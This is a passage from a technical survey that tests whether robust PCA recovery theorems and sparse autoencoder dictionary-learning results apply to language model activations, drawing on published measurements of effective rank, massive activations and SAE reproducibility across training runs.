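With β = 4μ²r/√(mn), the square root of the summed squared errors in L is then at most ε, for any ε the user chooses. Each entry of S is within ε/√(mn) of its true value, and S contains no false exceptions. This is the fourth kind of convergence. It doesn't require a well-chosen starting point, because AltProj always starts from L = 0. It also doesn't require an objective that decreases at every step, and AltProj has no fixed objective because the rank and threshold keep changing.

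One iteration in stage k takes on the order of kmn operations, so the whole run takes on the order of r²mn·log(1/ε). Netrapalli and colleagues contrast this with m²n/ε for convex solvers. The difference is smaller if we include the constants. For 24 directions in a 2304-by-100,000 matrix and ε a millionth of the size of M − S after step 1, their formula gives about 200 iterations per stage (with a natural logarithm). All 24 stages together take about as much computation as 26 full SVDs, whereas PCP needed 16 or 17 partial SVDs in the simulations by Candès and colleagues.

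### The bound for 2304 coordinates

For r = 24 and a perfectly incoherent L, with μ = 1, the permitted fraction is 1/(512 × 24) = 1/12,288. A token has 2304 coordinates, so it may have at most

2304/12,288 = 0.19

exceptions. The limit applies to every token separately, and a token can't have a fifth of an exception, so S has to be zero. In that case ordinary PCA would find L as well. The theorem therefore says nothing useful about a matrix of this size and rank.

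Adding tokens doesn't raise the limit on exceptions per token, because that limit depends on the number of coordinates. Allowing one exception per token would require a layer with 12,288 coordinates or a low-rank part of rank 4 or less. If μ² is 2, the rank can be at most 2.

The constant of 512 may be slightly too small for rectangular matrices. The proof handles them by embedding them in symmetric matrices, which multiplies μ by √3 and divides the fraction of exceptions by √2. Applying the condition for symmetric matrices to these new values would raise the constant to about 1,090.

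Apart from the constant, the bound can't be improved much. Netrapalli and colleagues consider a matrix with r equal blocks of ones along the diagonal. With r = 24, each block covers 96 coordinates. An S that cancels one block has 96 exceptions on each affected token, a fraction of 1/24, and the block can't be detected from the sum. So for exceptions in arbitrary positions, the true limit at this size is between 0.19 and 96 per token. Hsu and colleagues' condition, which rules out hidden exchanges between the two parts, holds for up to 31 exceptions per token.

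The version of the theorem that allows noise is also strict. No entry of the noise may exceed σᵣ(L)/(100n), where σᵣ(L) is the smallest nonzero singular value of L. With 100,000 tokens, this limit is about 0.15 percent of the typical entry contributed by the weakest shared direction.

### Experiments beyond the bound

Netrapalli and colleagues also tested AltProj on problems far outside the range of their theorem. They generated L from random Gaussian factors and placed the exceptions at random. In the densest tests, L had rank 5 and 40 percent of the entries were exceptions, about a thousand times the fraction the theorem permits for that rank. AltProj's running time grew much more slowly than the convex solver's as the exceptions became denser or as the rank or μ increased.

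They report that the method recovered both parts exactly, but their plots show how long it took to bring L + S within a relative error of 0.001 of M. That error measures how well the sum fits M, and a good fit doesn't establish that L and S are each correct. The tests were also favourable to the method, because they gave the solver the value of μ used to generate the data and put the nonzero entries of S in random positions, which are easier to handle than the arrangements the theorem has to cover.

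The experiments also used a different threshold from the theorem's. They set ζ = μσₖ₊₁/√n, without the term that halves at every iteration, because this was much faster and still gave exact recovery. In the 2304-by-100,000 example with μ = 1, this would multiply the singular value by 0.0032 instead of the theorem's 0.0063. In the film matrix with an entry of 1000, setting β = 1/√n puts the first threshold at about 447, which removes that entry before the first SVD. The convex solver also needed tuning, because the standard λ = 1/√n didn't give exact recovery with a spiky L. The experiments used λ = μ/√n instead.

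On real videos, AltProj was between about 3 and 27 times as fast as the convex solver. For two of them, Netrapalli and colleagues report the rank of L and the number of nonzeros in S, from which we can work out how sparse S really was:

| Video | Solver | Seconds | Rank of L | Share of S that is nonzero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | AltProj | 292 | 20 | 91% |
| Shopping mall | Convex | 783 | 286 | 82% |
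| Curtain | AltProj | 40 | 1 | 89% |
| Curtain | Convex | 989 | 701 | 70% |

Neither solver produced a sparse S. The model has no separate term for small noise, so S must absorb whatever L misses for the sum to match M closely. The pictures still look well separated because viewers don't notice tiny values. A researcher who collected every nonzero entry of S from an activation matrix would mostly get these small leftovers.

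In a third video, of an escalator, AltProj left the moving steps out of the background, while the convex solver included them. Netrapalli and colleagues think the steps arguably belong to the foreground, but neither the video nor neural network activations have a true split to compare with.

### Gradient descent on the factors

AltProj still needs an SVD in every iteration. Yi and co-authors avoid this by writing L = UV and improving the factors directly. According to Ma and Aybat, their method has two phases. First, a sorting step picks out the large entries of M as a rough S, and one SVD of M − S provides the initial U and V. After that, the method alternates between two updates:

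1. Compute the mismatch R = UV + S − M, then take a gradient step by subtracting small multiples of RVᵀ from U and of UᵀR from V.
2. Recompute S from M − UV, keeping only a limited fraction of the entries in each row and each column.

Each multiplication in the first update takes about mnr operations, the same order as one pass of a partial SVD. In the running example, the factors hold roughly one hundredth as many numbers as L.

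The limit in the second update stops S from filling a row or column and so resembling a low-rank matrix. But it is only suitable if no row or column has more exceptional values than the limit allows. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and one coordinate has exceptional values on 5,000 of 100,000 tokens. S can hold only 1,000 of them, and the other 4,000 have to go into L or remain as errors. GoDec, which limits only the total number of nonzero entries in S, could keep all 5,000 there.

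Yi and co-authors prove that their method converges to the true L and S at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. The proof requires incoherence, a suitable step size and a good starting point, which the first phase is designed to find. Gradient descent on a product can stall from a bad starting point, as it did for uv.

### Assumptions about the iterates

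Some theorems make assumptions about the solver's intermediate results as well as the data. Kyrillidis and Cevher (2012), in *MATRIX ALPS*, analyse the SpaRCS method. In each iteration, it adds promising directions and positions to those it has already selected, fits the data on the enlarged set, and cuts the result back to the permitted rank and number of exceptions. Their bounds imply that, without noise, the combined error in L and S roughly halves with each iteration.

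Kyrillidis and Cevher also guarantee convergence to the true parts, but only if every intermediate L is spread out and every intermediate S has randomly placed exceptions. They say they can't ensure that these conditions hold. Netrapalli and colleagues' proof doesn't have this gap, because it shows by induction that AltProj's errors always stay within the true support.

Kyrillidis and Cevher's theorem also assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the size of sparse and low-rank matrices. They count fully observed robust PCA as a special case. Ma and Aybat, discussing similar methods, say that robust PCA doesn't satisfy the condition those proofs need. For example, if L has a single 1 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, and S is its negative, then L + S is zero even though neither matrix is.

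The table compares these results with GreBsmo and LMaFit, two other factor methods covered in Ma and Aybat's 2018 survey. GreBsmo uses an l1 penalty on S, and LMaFit minimises the sum of absolute errors, as in the 6-by-6 example. The table is based on that survey and the papers by Netrapalli and colleagues and by Kyrillidis and Cevher.

| Solver | What its proof establishes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
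| GreBsmo | nothing about convergence | none |
| LMaFit | convergence | successive iterates get arbitrarily close |
| GoDec | convergence to a local minimum | start near an exact split |
| SpaRCS | convergence to the true L and S | conditions on the measurements and on every iterate |
| Factored gradient descent | convergence to the true L and S | incoherence, good start, suitable step size |
| AltProj | convergence to the true L and S | incoherence, at most 1/(512μ²r) exceptions per row and column |

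The strength of a method's proof is a poor guide to its speed or its performance on a particular dataset. Ma and Aybat report that GreBsmo, which has no convergence guarantee, was around 30 to 100 times faster than GoDec and a convex solver at extracting the foreground from videos.

### When the rank is wrong

All of these methods need the user to choose a rank, and nobody knows the right one for activations. AltProj's theorem requires only that the true rank is at most r, so it allows an overestimate, but the permitted fraction of exceptions is inversely proportional to r. Setting r to 48 instead of 24 halves that fraction. Without noise, AltProj stops early once the remaining singular values are negligible. With noise, they never become negligible, and the extra stages can add directions that fit noise or absorb exceptions. GoDec always uses all the directions and exceptions it is allowed,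 so if s is too large, it fills the remaining places in S with the largest noise entries.

Entering too few directions is worse than entering too many. If L has 25 directions and we enter 24, the missing one has to count as noise. AltProj's noise condition then requires its singular value to be about 660 times smaller than the 24th, even if the direction is spread perfectly evenly. If the 25th direction is stronger than that, lowering the threshold would move many of the errors left by that direction into S as false exceptions. AltProj already computes the next singular value of M − S to set its threshold, so comparing it with the last one included takes almost no extra computation.

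## Do real activations meet the conditions of the theorems?

The recovery theorems for PCP and AltProj assume that L has low rank and spreads over many coordinates and tokens, that the exceptions in S are scattered, and that any further noise is small. We can compare language model activations with each condition, though researchers have measured some only indirectly.

### How many dimensions activations fill

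Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measure the dimension of activations by their effective rank, a definition from 2007. After subtracting the average activation, they compute the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … and divide each by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. If the nonzero values are unequal, the effective rank is lower than the number of them.

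They took 10 million 4096-dimensional vectors from each of three places in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The effective rank was about 60 percent of the full dimension for the attention output, and about 90 percent for the MLP output and the residual stream. Sampling error is negligible, since the attention output's effective rank averaged 2523 across five separate samples of 10 million vectors, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

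They also tested how many directions the model needs. They kept only the activations' directions with the largest singular values, ran the model on the result, and measured its prediction loss on a scale where 0 percent is the loss when zeros replace the activations and 100 percent is the original loss. Recovering more than 99 percent required 39.1 percent of the directions for the attention output, 95.3 percent for the MLP output and 96.9 percent for the residual stream.

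Even the attention output therefore needs about 1,600 directions. For a matrix of this size, the PCP theorem covers a rank of at most 15.8, ignoring constant factors, which is about a hundredth of that. Wang and colleagues trace the attention output's lower rank partly to the matrix that maps the attention heads' outputs into the residual stream. The heads write into overlapping subspaces, so their combined output spans fewer dimensions than the heads' separate dimensions add up to.

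The residual stream doesn't always have a higher effective rank than the attention output. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the residual stream's effective rank was 990 and the attention output's was 1122. In Qwen3-8B, the residual stream's effective rank was 3140 on Chinese text and 2000 on computer code. A result for one model on one kind of text may therefore not hold for other models or other kinds of text.

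### Can low rank plus sparse still fit?

A matrix M with a high effective rank can still have a low-rank part L. Effective rank describes the whole matrix, and a sparse S usually has full rank, so M = L + S should have full rank too. For example, suppose 24 of the 4096 singular values are 10 and the rest are 1. The 24 directions with the larger values hold 37 percent of the variance, but the effective rank is still 93 percent of the dimension.

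It is harder to determine what remains after we subtract a low-rank part. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) removed the first principal component from the activations of nine models and measured how much of the remaining variance the next 64 components missed. They also repeated the measurement after choosing the best 64 components separately for each token.

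| Model | Missed by the next 64 components | Missed by each token's best 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74% | 64% |

Gemma-2-2B has 2304 coordinates, like the running example. In this experiment, the first component of its activations held about 78 percent of the variance, so 65 components leave out about 11 percent. Measured by the square root of the summed squares, this remainder is about a third as large as the activations.

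If we treat the remainder as noise, the error bound for stable PCP with 100,000 tokens is more than 5,000 times the size of M, ignoring the constant. Loss measurements on Llama's residual stream also suggest that much of this remainder isn't noise, because the model needs nearly all the directions.

The remainder could instead go in S, but only if it is concentrated in a few entries. At rank 24, Hsu and colleagues' condition allows at most 31 nonzero entries per token in S, even in the best case. If the remainder's entries followed a normal distribution, the 31 largest of a token's 2304 entries would hold only about 11 percent of the remainder's squared size. Real entries may have heavier tails, and neither paper reports how concentrated they are. Still, the measurements give little support to modelling the residual stream as a few shared directions plus a few exceptional coordinates. A sparse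 part is more plausible if it can use directions other than the coordinate axes, which requires a dictionary.

### Massive activations

The clearest exceptions in individual coordinates are massive activations, the extremely large values that a few tokens have in a few "outlier" coordinates. According to Delisle and Tan, early MLP layers write these values, which can be almost the same regardless of the text. The values help create attention sinks, tokens that attention heads weight heavily even when their content isn't relevant.

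A few such values can dominate the variance. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded vectors whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean before computing effective ranks. Delisle and Tan kept them, and measured the first principal component's share of the variance at the output of each model's middle layer. They used about 10,000 tokens per model, taken from up to 128 passages of at most 128 tokens each in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then dropped the first position of each passage, and finally any special tokens such as start markers, recomputing the component each time. The table numbers layers from zero.

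| Model and layer | All tokens | Without first positions | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 96.66% | 3.89% | 3.89% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 6 | 92.41% | 88.16% | 88.16% |
| Pythia-1.4B, layer 12 | 95.65% | 91.60% | 91.60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 96.59% | 2.85% | 2.85% |
| Same, no start marker added | 98.24% | 91.25% | 91.25% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 14 | 99.87% | 99.68% | 99.68% |
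| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 76.52% | 66.73% | 14.87% |
| Same, no start marker added | 8.79% | 8.69% | 8.72% |

Delisle and Tan explain that dropping the first position removes the dominant component when massive activations are mainly at that position. They contrast Llama-3.1-8B, where this happens, with Qwen-2.5-7B, where it does not. The same explanation fits GPT-2 and the Pythia models. In a separate sample, 1.40 percent of GPT-2's tokens had very large activations, close to the share of tokens in first position. In Pythia-1.4B, 2.87 percent did, so many of those tokens must be at other positions.

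The first component's share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, it is 5 percent at the embedding, 21 percent after layer 1, 59 percent after layer 2 and 93 percent after layer 3. It falls to 64 percent after the last layer and to 6 percent after the final normalisation. In three untrained copies of the model, it stays between about 3.7 and 5 percent throughout, so training produces the dominant component.

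Activations can have a dominant first component and still have a high effective rank. If one direction holds 96.59 percent of the variance in a 4096-dimensional space and the other directions share the rest equally, the effective rank is still 69 percent of the dimension. This happens because effective rank is computed from the singular values, while variance is computed from their squares, which gives the largest one far more weight.

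### Incoherence

Neither paper reports an incoherence parameter, but the GPT-2 figures imply a lower bound for the token side. The fall from 96.66 to 3.89 percent is possible only if the first positions account for at least 98 percent of the component's squared size. At most 128 of the 9,811 tokens are in first positions. If L consisted of this component alone, its incoherence parameter μ₀ would be at least 0.98 × 9,811/128, or about 75, compared with a best possible value of 1.

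The coordinate side could be worse. If the component lay entirely along one coordinate axis, μ₀ would be at least m/r for a low-rank part of any rank r that included it. Substituting this into the rank condition of Candès and colleagues gives

r ≤ ρᵣ · r/(log n)²,

where n is the number of tokens, assuming n ≥ m. For 100,000 tokens, the constant ρᵣ would have to be at least 132. A constant that large would allow a perfectly incoherent L with 2304 coordinates to have full rank, which no recovery theorem could permit. So the theorem can't cover any L that contains a coordinate axis. Massive activations usually involve a few coordinates instead of exactly one, so the violation in a real model may be less extreme.

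### A worked example

A small example has four coordinates and eight tokens, from two documents of four tokens each. Coordinate 1 is very large on the first token of each document, and the other coordinates share a pattern.

```
             document 1           document 2
coord. 1   100   0   0   0      100   0   0   0
coord. 2     1   1  -1  -1       -1  -1   1   1
coord. 3     1   1  -1  -1       -1  -1   1   1
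coord. 4     1   1  -1  -1       -1  -1   1   1
```

The two entries of 100 form a matrix that is both sparse and of rank one. Its column space is the axis of coordinate 1, and its row space involves only tokens 1 and 5. Its incoherence parameter is 4. A rank-one matrix with four coordinates can't have a higher value unless its row space is more concentrated. The support isn't random either, since both entries are in the same row and each is at the start of a document.

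We can put the outliers in S, so that L has rank one and S has two nonzeros, or in L, so that L has rank two and S is empty. As with the film matrix, the choice depends on λ. The first split is better when λ is between 1/24 and 1/2, and the second is better when λ is above 1/2.

The theorems do not determine whether the outliers belong to L or S, because incoherence fails if they are in L and the support is too concentrated if they are in S. Suppose that in the 2304-by-100,000 example, one coordinate is exceptional on 1,400 tokens, roughly GPT-2's share of large activations. At rank 24, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' theorem allows at most two exceptions in a coordinate, and AltProj's theorem allows eight. Candès and colleagues assume that the exceptions are in random positions, which would spread 1,400 of them over many coordinates.

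Hsu and colleagues' test for hidden exchanges between L and S is easier to pass. If the rest of L is perfectly incoherent and there are no other exceptions, αβ is about 0.41, below the limit of 1. The split with the outliers in S is then locally unique at rank 24, but passing the test is no reason to prefer it to the rank-25 split with them in L.

In the small example, the largest singular value belongs to the outliers and accounts for 99.88 percent of the sum of squares, so PCA (here a rank-one SVD) returns the outliers as L. PCP with λ = 1/√8 instead puts the outliers in S and the shared pattern in L. The PCP objective is 75.6 for this split, compared with 146.3 when everything is in L.

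A certificate confirms that PCP's answer is the unique minimizer of its objective. The certificate's entries are 0.354 at the two outliers, zero elsewhere in row 1, and 0.204 times the shared pattern in the other rows. So PCP can have a unique solution even on a matrix that doesn't meet the conditions of its recovery theorem.

### How preprocessing changes the answer

Common preprocessing steps change both the first component and the sparsity of the example:

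| Preprocessing | First component | Its share of the sum of squares | Exceptions if L is the shared pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | outliers | 99.88% | 2 |
| Subtract each coordinate's mean | outliers | 99.84% | 8 |
| Drop the first token of each document | shared pattern | 100% | 0 |
| Scale each token to length 1 | shared pattern | 75% | 2 |

Centring makes row 1 dense. Its mean is 25, so the outliers become 75 and the six zeros become −25. PCP then no longer has a unique answer. It can leave all eight values in S, or it can move 25 of each value's magnitude into L, which leaves two nonzero entries of 50 in that row of S and gives L rank two. Both options, and every split between them, give the same objective value, 111.0. In a larger matrix, if a coordinate had an outlier of 1,000 on 1.4 percent of tokens, centring would shift that coordinate by −14 on all the remaining tokens. Subtracting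 the median instead would leave the zeros in this example unchanged.

Dropping first tokens works here because both outliers are at the start of a document. If the second outlier were on token 7 instead of token 5, it would remain, and the first component would still hold more than 99.8 percent of the sum of squares. Pythia-160M is like this second case.

Scaling tokens to the same length preserves the rank of L and the positions of the exceptions, because it only multiplies columns by positive numbers. But it shrinks the ordinary coordinates of an outlier token, in the example from 1 to 0.01, while those of the other tokens become 0.58. Any shared structure on the outlier tokens is then hard to detect in noisy data.

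Another option is to discard tokens with very long activation vectors, but the filter has to be checked at every layer. Delisle and Tan tried this on Qwen3-8B-Base. At layer 7, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same 0.80 percent of tokens, which lowered the first component's share from 99.71 to 2.91 percent. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median removed no tokens and left the share at about 75 percent, while a cutoff of 5 times the median lowered it to 8 percent.

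Whitening goes further by rescaling the principal components to roughly equal variance, which largely removes any dominant low-rank part. It also replaces the original coordinates with principal components, so an exception in one coordinate usually spreads over many entries.

None of these steps shows that the outliers are unimportant to the model. Delisle and Tan replaced the first component's value on each token with its overall average, which raised GPT-2's prediction loss from 3.93 to 4.73 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 2.60 to 4.61. When they used the average for each token position instead, the loss barely changed in either model. So in these two models, the component seems to matter mainly through its average value at each position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the position averages still raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so the component's variation among tokens at the same position must also matter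 there.

A low-rank part chosen because it explains a large share of the variance could easily miss a subspace the model relies on. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used the weights of six models to find a two-dimensional subspace that differs from those identified by PCA or outlier coordinates. Deleting it reduced the models' ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text by 82 to 96 percent.

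### Tests with a known answer

None of these activation studies measures incoherence directly, and none runs robust PCA on language model activations where the correct split is known. Candès et al. and Netrapalli et al. test solvers against known answers, but on synthetic matrices. So these papers give no direct evidence of how often a solver would recover the right L and S from language model activations.

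Small models trained on artificial data could provide part of such a test. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by five independent hidden processes. Tracking the processes separately requires 10 dimensions, while representing all their combinations requires 242. In a model with 120 coordinates, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95 percent of the variance fell to about 10 during training. Models with 480 coordinates gave similar results, even though they had room for the 242-dimensional representation.

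Activations can therefore have low rank when a few simple processes generate the data, but ordinary text is not generated this way. Shai and colleagues analysed these models with PCA and linear regression. Because theory predicts the subspaces, a researcher could add exceptions at known positions, including repeated outliers in one coordinate, and check whether a robust PCA solver recovers both the sparse and low-rank parts. The researcher could add the same exceptions to activations from a full-sized language model, but the true low-rank part would still be unknown.

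## What changes when the sparse part uses a learned dictionary?

The model M = L + DZ is more plausible for activations than M = L + S. The columns of D are feature directions, and each column of Z holds one token's latents. For the layer with 2304 coordinates, suppose D has 16,384 columns and 40 latents are active on each token.

### When the dictionary is known

Mardani, Mateos and Giannakis study this model with a known D in *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices*. In their main application, M holds traffic measurements from the links of a computer network, and D records which links each flow of traffic crosses. L is the normal traffic, and Z contains the few abnormal flows. Their method is PCP with one change:

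minimise ‖L‖* + λ‖Z‖₁, subject to L + DZ = M.

Two kinds of change can now leave M the same. As in ordinary robust PCA, a matrix can be subtracted from L and added to DZ if L stays low-rank and Z stays sparse. Z can also change while L and DZ stay the same, because D has more columns than rows, so some combinations of its columns add up to zero. Mardani and colleagues prove that if we know the tangent space T(L) and the support of Z, the split is unique exactly when neither change is possible.

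The second change requires columns that overlap. Let θ be the largest absolute cosine between two columns of D, and suppose that two different codes, each with at most k active latents, give the same activation. Their difference combines at most 2k columns into zero. If (2k − 1)θ < 1, the column with the largest coefficient overlaps too little with the others for them to cancel it, so the code is unique. We can rewrite the condition as

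k < ½(1 + 1/θ).

With 16,384 columns in 2,304 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.019, so this test can guarantee that a code is unique only if it has at most 26 active latents. If even one pair has a cosine of 0.5, that limit falls to one. Many codes with more active latents will still be unique, because the limit is based on the worst choice of columns.

To separate L from DZ, incoherence must measure how much of each column of D, instead of each coordinate axis, lies in the column space of L. If a column of D lies in that space, its latent's contribution can move into L on any token without raising the rank. A massive activation in one coordinate is therefore a problem for this condition only if D has a column close to that coordinate's axis. The condition on the tokens, qⱼ, stays the same.

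Mardani and colleagues proved that some λ recovers the true L and Z exactly if all these overlaps are small enough and Z has few nonzeros in every row and column. The conditions are very strict. One is that a sum of several terms, including θsq, stays below 1, where s is the number of nonzeros in Z and q is the largest qⱼ. In the example, s is 4 million and q is at least 24/100,000, so θsq is at least 0.019 × 960, or about 18. If the columns of D have equal length, this condition fails even with an average of one active latent per token.

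The theorem also uses a restricted isometry constant, which measures how much D can stretch or shrink a sparse code. Computing this constant is NP-hard, so checking the theorem's conditions for a given D is generally impractical. Mardani and colleagues instead show that certain random matrices satisfy them with high probability.

*A Dictionary-Based Generalization of Robust PCA with Applications to Target Localization* (Rambhatla, Li and colleagues, 2019) applies the model to hyperspectral images, which record a whole spectrum at each pixel. The columns of D are the known spectra of the target material. Interpretability researchers don't have a list of the directions a language model uses, so they have to learn D.

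### Why both coding and learning are hard

Finding a token's sparsest code is already NP-hard when D is known and L is zero. The standard proof uses exact cover, the problem of deciding whether we can choose sets from a collection of three-element sets so that every element appears in exactly one chosen set. In the coding version, each set becomes a column of D with ones at its three elements and zeros elsewhere, and the activation is all ones. With six elements and the sets {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}, the first and third columns add up to the activation.

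A code with m/3 active latents can make at most m coordinates nonzero, three for each latent. Since the activation is nonzero in all m coordinates, the chosen sets can't overlap. Such a code therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution, and a fast method for finding sparsest codes would solve every such puzzle.

This doesn't prove that learning D is hard, since a learner can choose a dictionary for which coding is easy. Tillmann proved it separately in 2015. The difficulty is easiest to see when D is square and invertible. Then Z = D⁻¹M, so the learner seeks the invertible mixture of the rows of M that leaves the fewest nonzeros. This problem, called matrix sparsification, is NP-hard. As with robust PCA, these are worst-case results.

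### When the data determine the dictionary

Spielman, Wang and Wright proved in 2012 that a square dictionary D can be unique, up to the order and scale of its columns, if the latents are random and sparse. D can be any invertible matrix, so its columns may be very similar. The result requires on the order of m log m tokens, which is about 18,000 for m = 2304 if we ignore constants.

The proof also leads to an algorithm for finding Z. When D is invertible, every row of Z is a combination of the rows of M. A mixture of several rows of Z is usually denser than a single row, so the sparsest combinations of the rows of M are the rows of Z. A series of linear programmes finds them in polynomial time if the number of active latents per token is at most of order √m, which is 48 here. But SAEs use dictionaries with more columns than rows. The 16,384 rows of Z can't all be combinations of the 2304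 rows of M unless they are highly dependent, so the method can't find them all.

Hillar and Sommer cover these larger dictionaries. They assume that no two codes with at most k active latents give the same activation. If k = 2, the activations of tokens that use latents 1 and 2 span a plane, and those of tokens that use latents 1 and 3 span another. The two planes meet in a line, the direction of latent 1. With enough tokens for every combination of latents, any other dictionary that explains the data equally sparsely must contain the same lines.

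The sample sizes in these theorems are multiples of the number of possible combinations of active latents. With 16,384 latents, there are 134 million combinations of two and more than 10^120 combinations of 40. So although the theorems show that a large dictionary can be unique in principle, no dataset of activations could meet their sample requirement when 40 latents are active.

Barez and colleagues point out that uniqueness theorems also need the dictionary columns to be nearly perpendicular, which is probably not true of language model features. They describe recent work that tries to meet this condition by fine-tuning the language model together with an SAE while pushing the SAE's columns towards being perpendicular.

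### Spurious minima in SAE training

SAE training uses gradient descent on an encoder and a decoder, which doesn't solve either hard problem exactly. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified model of this process in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They assume that each activation is a non-negative combination of n true feature directions, leave out the bias terms, and treat each feature as if it appeared alone.

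If we fix which latents respond to which features, the error is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, and convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed. Tang and colleagues call this piecewise biconvex. The error need not be convex in both together, so gradient descent can still stall, as it did on (uv − 1)².

In one example of a stalled SAE, the data has two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and at most one latent can be active per token. Latent 1 activates on both features and always outputs (½, ½), while latent 2 never activates. The total squared error is 1, although using one latent per feature would reduce it to zero. Latent 2 receives no gradient because it is never active, and latent 1 can't reduce the error alone because no rank-one matrix fits two perpendicular unit vectors with an error below 1.

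Tang and colleagues prove that there are many partial minima with positive error. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the error, though changing both at once might. If an encoder can divide the features into groups, with one latent for each group and at least two features in some group, then there is a partial minimum with exactly that grouping and a positive error. The theorem doesn't establish how often training ends at one.

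A perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. Suppose the same two-feature example uses the ordinary ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, and both latents are active. Encoder directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), with decoder columns (2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2)/3, reproduce every token exactly, yet each decoder direction is 27 degrees away from the nearest feature. An l1 penalty on the latents would favour the true features here, but the error analysed in the theorems doesn't include one.

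The assumption that features appear alone is a serious limitation. The true error differs from the simplified one by at most a²C, where a bounds the expected number of active features and C is the largest possible squared error. This is 0.01C when a = 0.1, but with 40 active features it is 1600C, which is too large for the bound to be useful. The bound isn't useful even for the synthetic tests by Tang and colleagues, which have 1,000 features with about ten active at a time.

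In those tests, the standard TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest latents, still found 84.9 percent of the true features with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Tying some latents to known true features raised recovery of the remaining features to 87.6 percent. So an SAE can recover most of a dictionary even though the theory allows many wrong answers. The ReLU and JumpReLU versions recovered none at that threshold.

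On Llama 3.1 8B, restarting inactive latents during training lowered the final error. This is consistent with SAEs being able to get stuck with unused latents, but it doesn't show whether the restarted latents match true features.

### Two runs, two dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can check whether training twice produces the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed.

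The order of latents is arbitrary, so they first had to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

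The rule isn't especially strict, because a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of 45 degrees. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour, even if another latent had already been matched to it, gave almost the same result.

With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in one still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in another SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who finds no latent for a concept in one SAE therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

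Agreement depends on how the SAE is built and trained. It fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or allowed more of them to be active, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an l1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones. In earlier studies of smaller l1 SAEs on GPT-2, more than 90 percent of latents were shared.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many local minima of the training objective. Two runs could also disagree because several dictionaries fit equally well, or because training stopped too early. Agreement rises with longer training, which suggests that stopping too early explains part of the disagreement.

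### A definition of SAE identifiability

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if any two runs, given unlimited data, produce almost the same dictionary and almost the same latents on almost every input. The latents may differ in order and sign. Two runs could agree on the wrong features, but if they disagree, at least one has not found the true features.

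Two encoders with the same dictionary D can be equally accurate but activate different latents on some inputs. Nelson and colleagues prove that there is a dictionary for which every continuous encoder has such an alternative. This might happen, for example, if two columns of the dictionary are identical, because an encoder can use either one.

They name three obstacles to identifiability and propose a change for each:

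- Standard latents can't be negative, so SAEs often learn both a direction and its opposite. The proposed SAE keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign.
- Columns that are active together may be too similar. A penalty pushes them towards being perpendicular.
- The encoder may be too simple to find the right latents. Five repeated steps replace the single pass, so that the latents chosen in one step can affect the choice in the next.

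The penalty is a practical version of restricted isometry. With 4,096 latents and 40 active, there are about 10^96 sets of columns to check, so the theory covers only pairs of supports that occur in the data. For two columns with cosine c, the penalty is c². For a larger set, it is the sum of a column's squared cosines with all the others, averaged over the columns. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.10. The standard SAE on Pythia-160M scored 0.18, and adding the penalty lowered this to 0.11, close to the value for random directions.

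Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs nearly agree if the columns pass this test, the reconstruction error is small on almost every input, and the supports vary enough. The last condition requires every latent to have pairs of tokens that share it and no other latent, just as Hillar and Sommer's planes meet in one line. A latent that is active on every token breaks this assumption for all the others.

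They then trained several SAEs of each type and compared them in pairs. In the table, the first number is the average cosine between matched dictionary columns. The second is the overlap between active latents, meaning the number active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (an image model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.606, 0.113 | 0.813, 0.398 | 0.836, 0.519 |
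| Negative latents allowed | 0.935, 0.487 | 0.873, 0.631 | 0.862, 0.524 |
| Penalty added | 0.933, 0.487 | 0.858, 0.526 | 0.846, 0.585 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.999, 0.997 | 0.797, 0.375 | 0.807, 0.356 |

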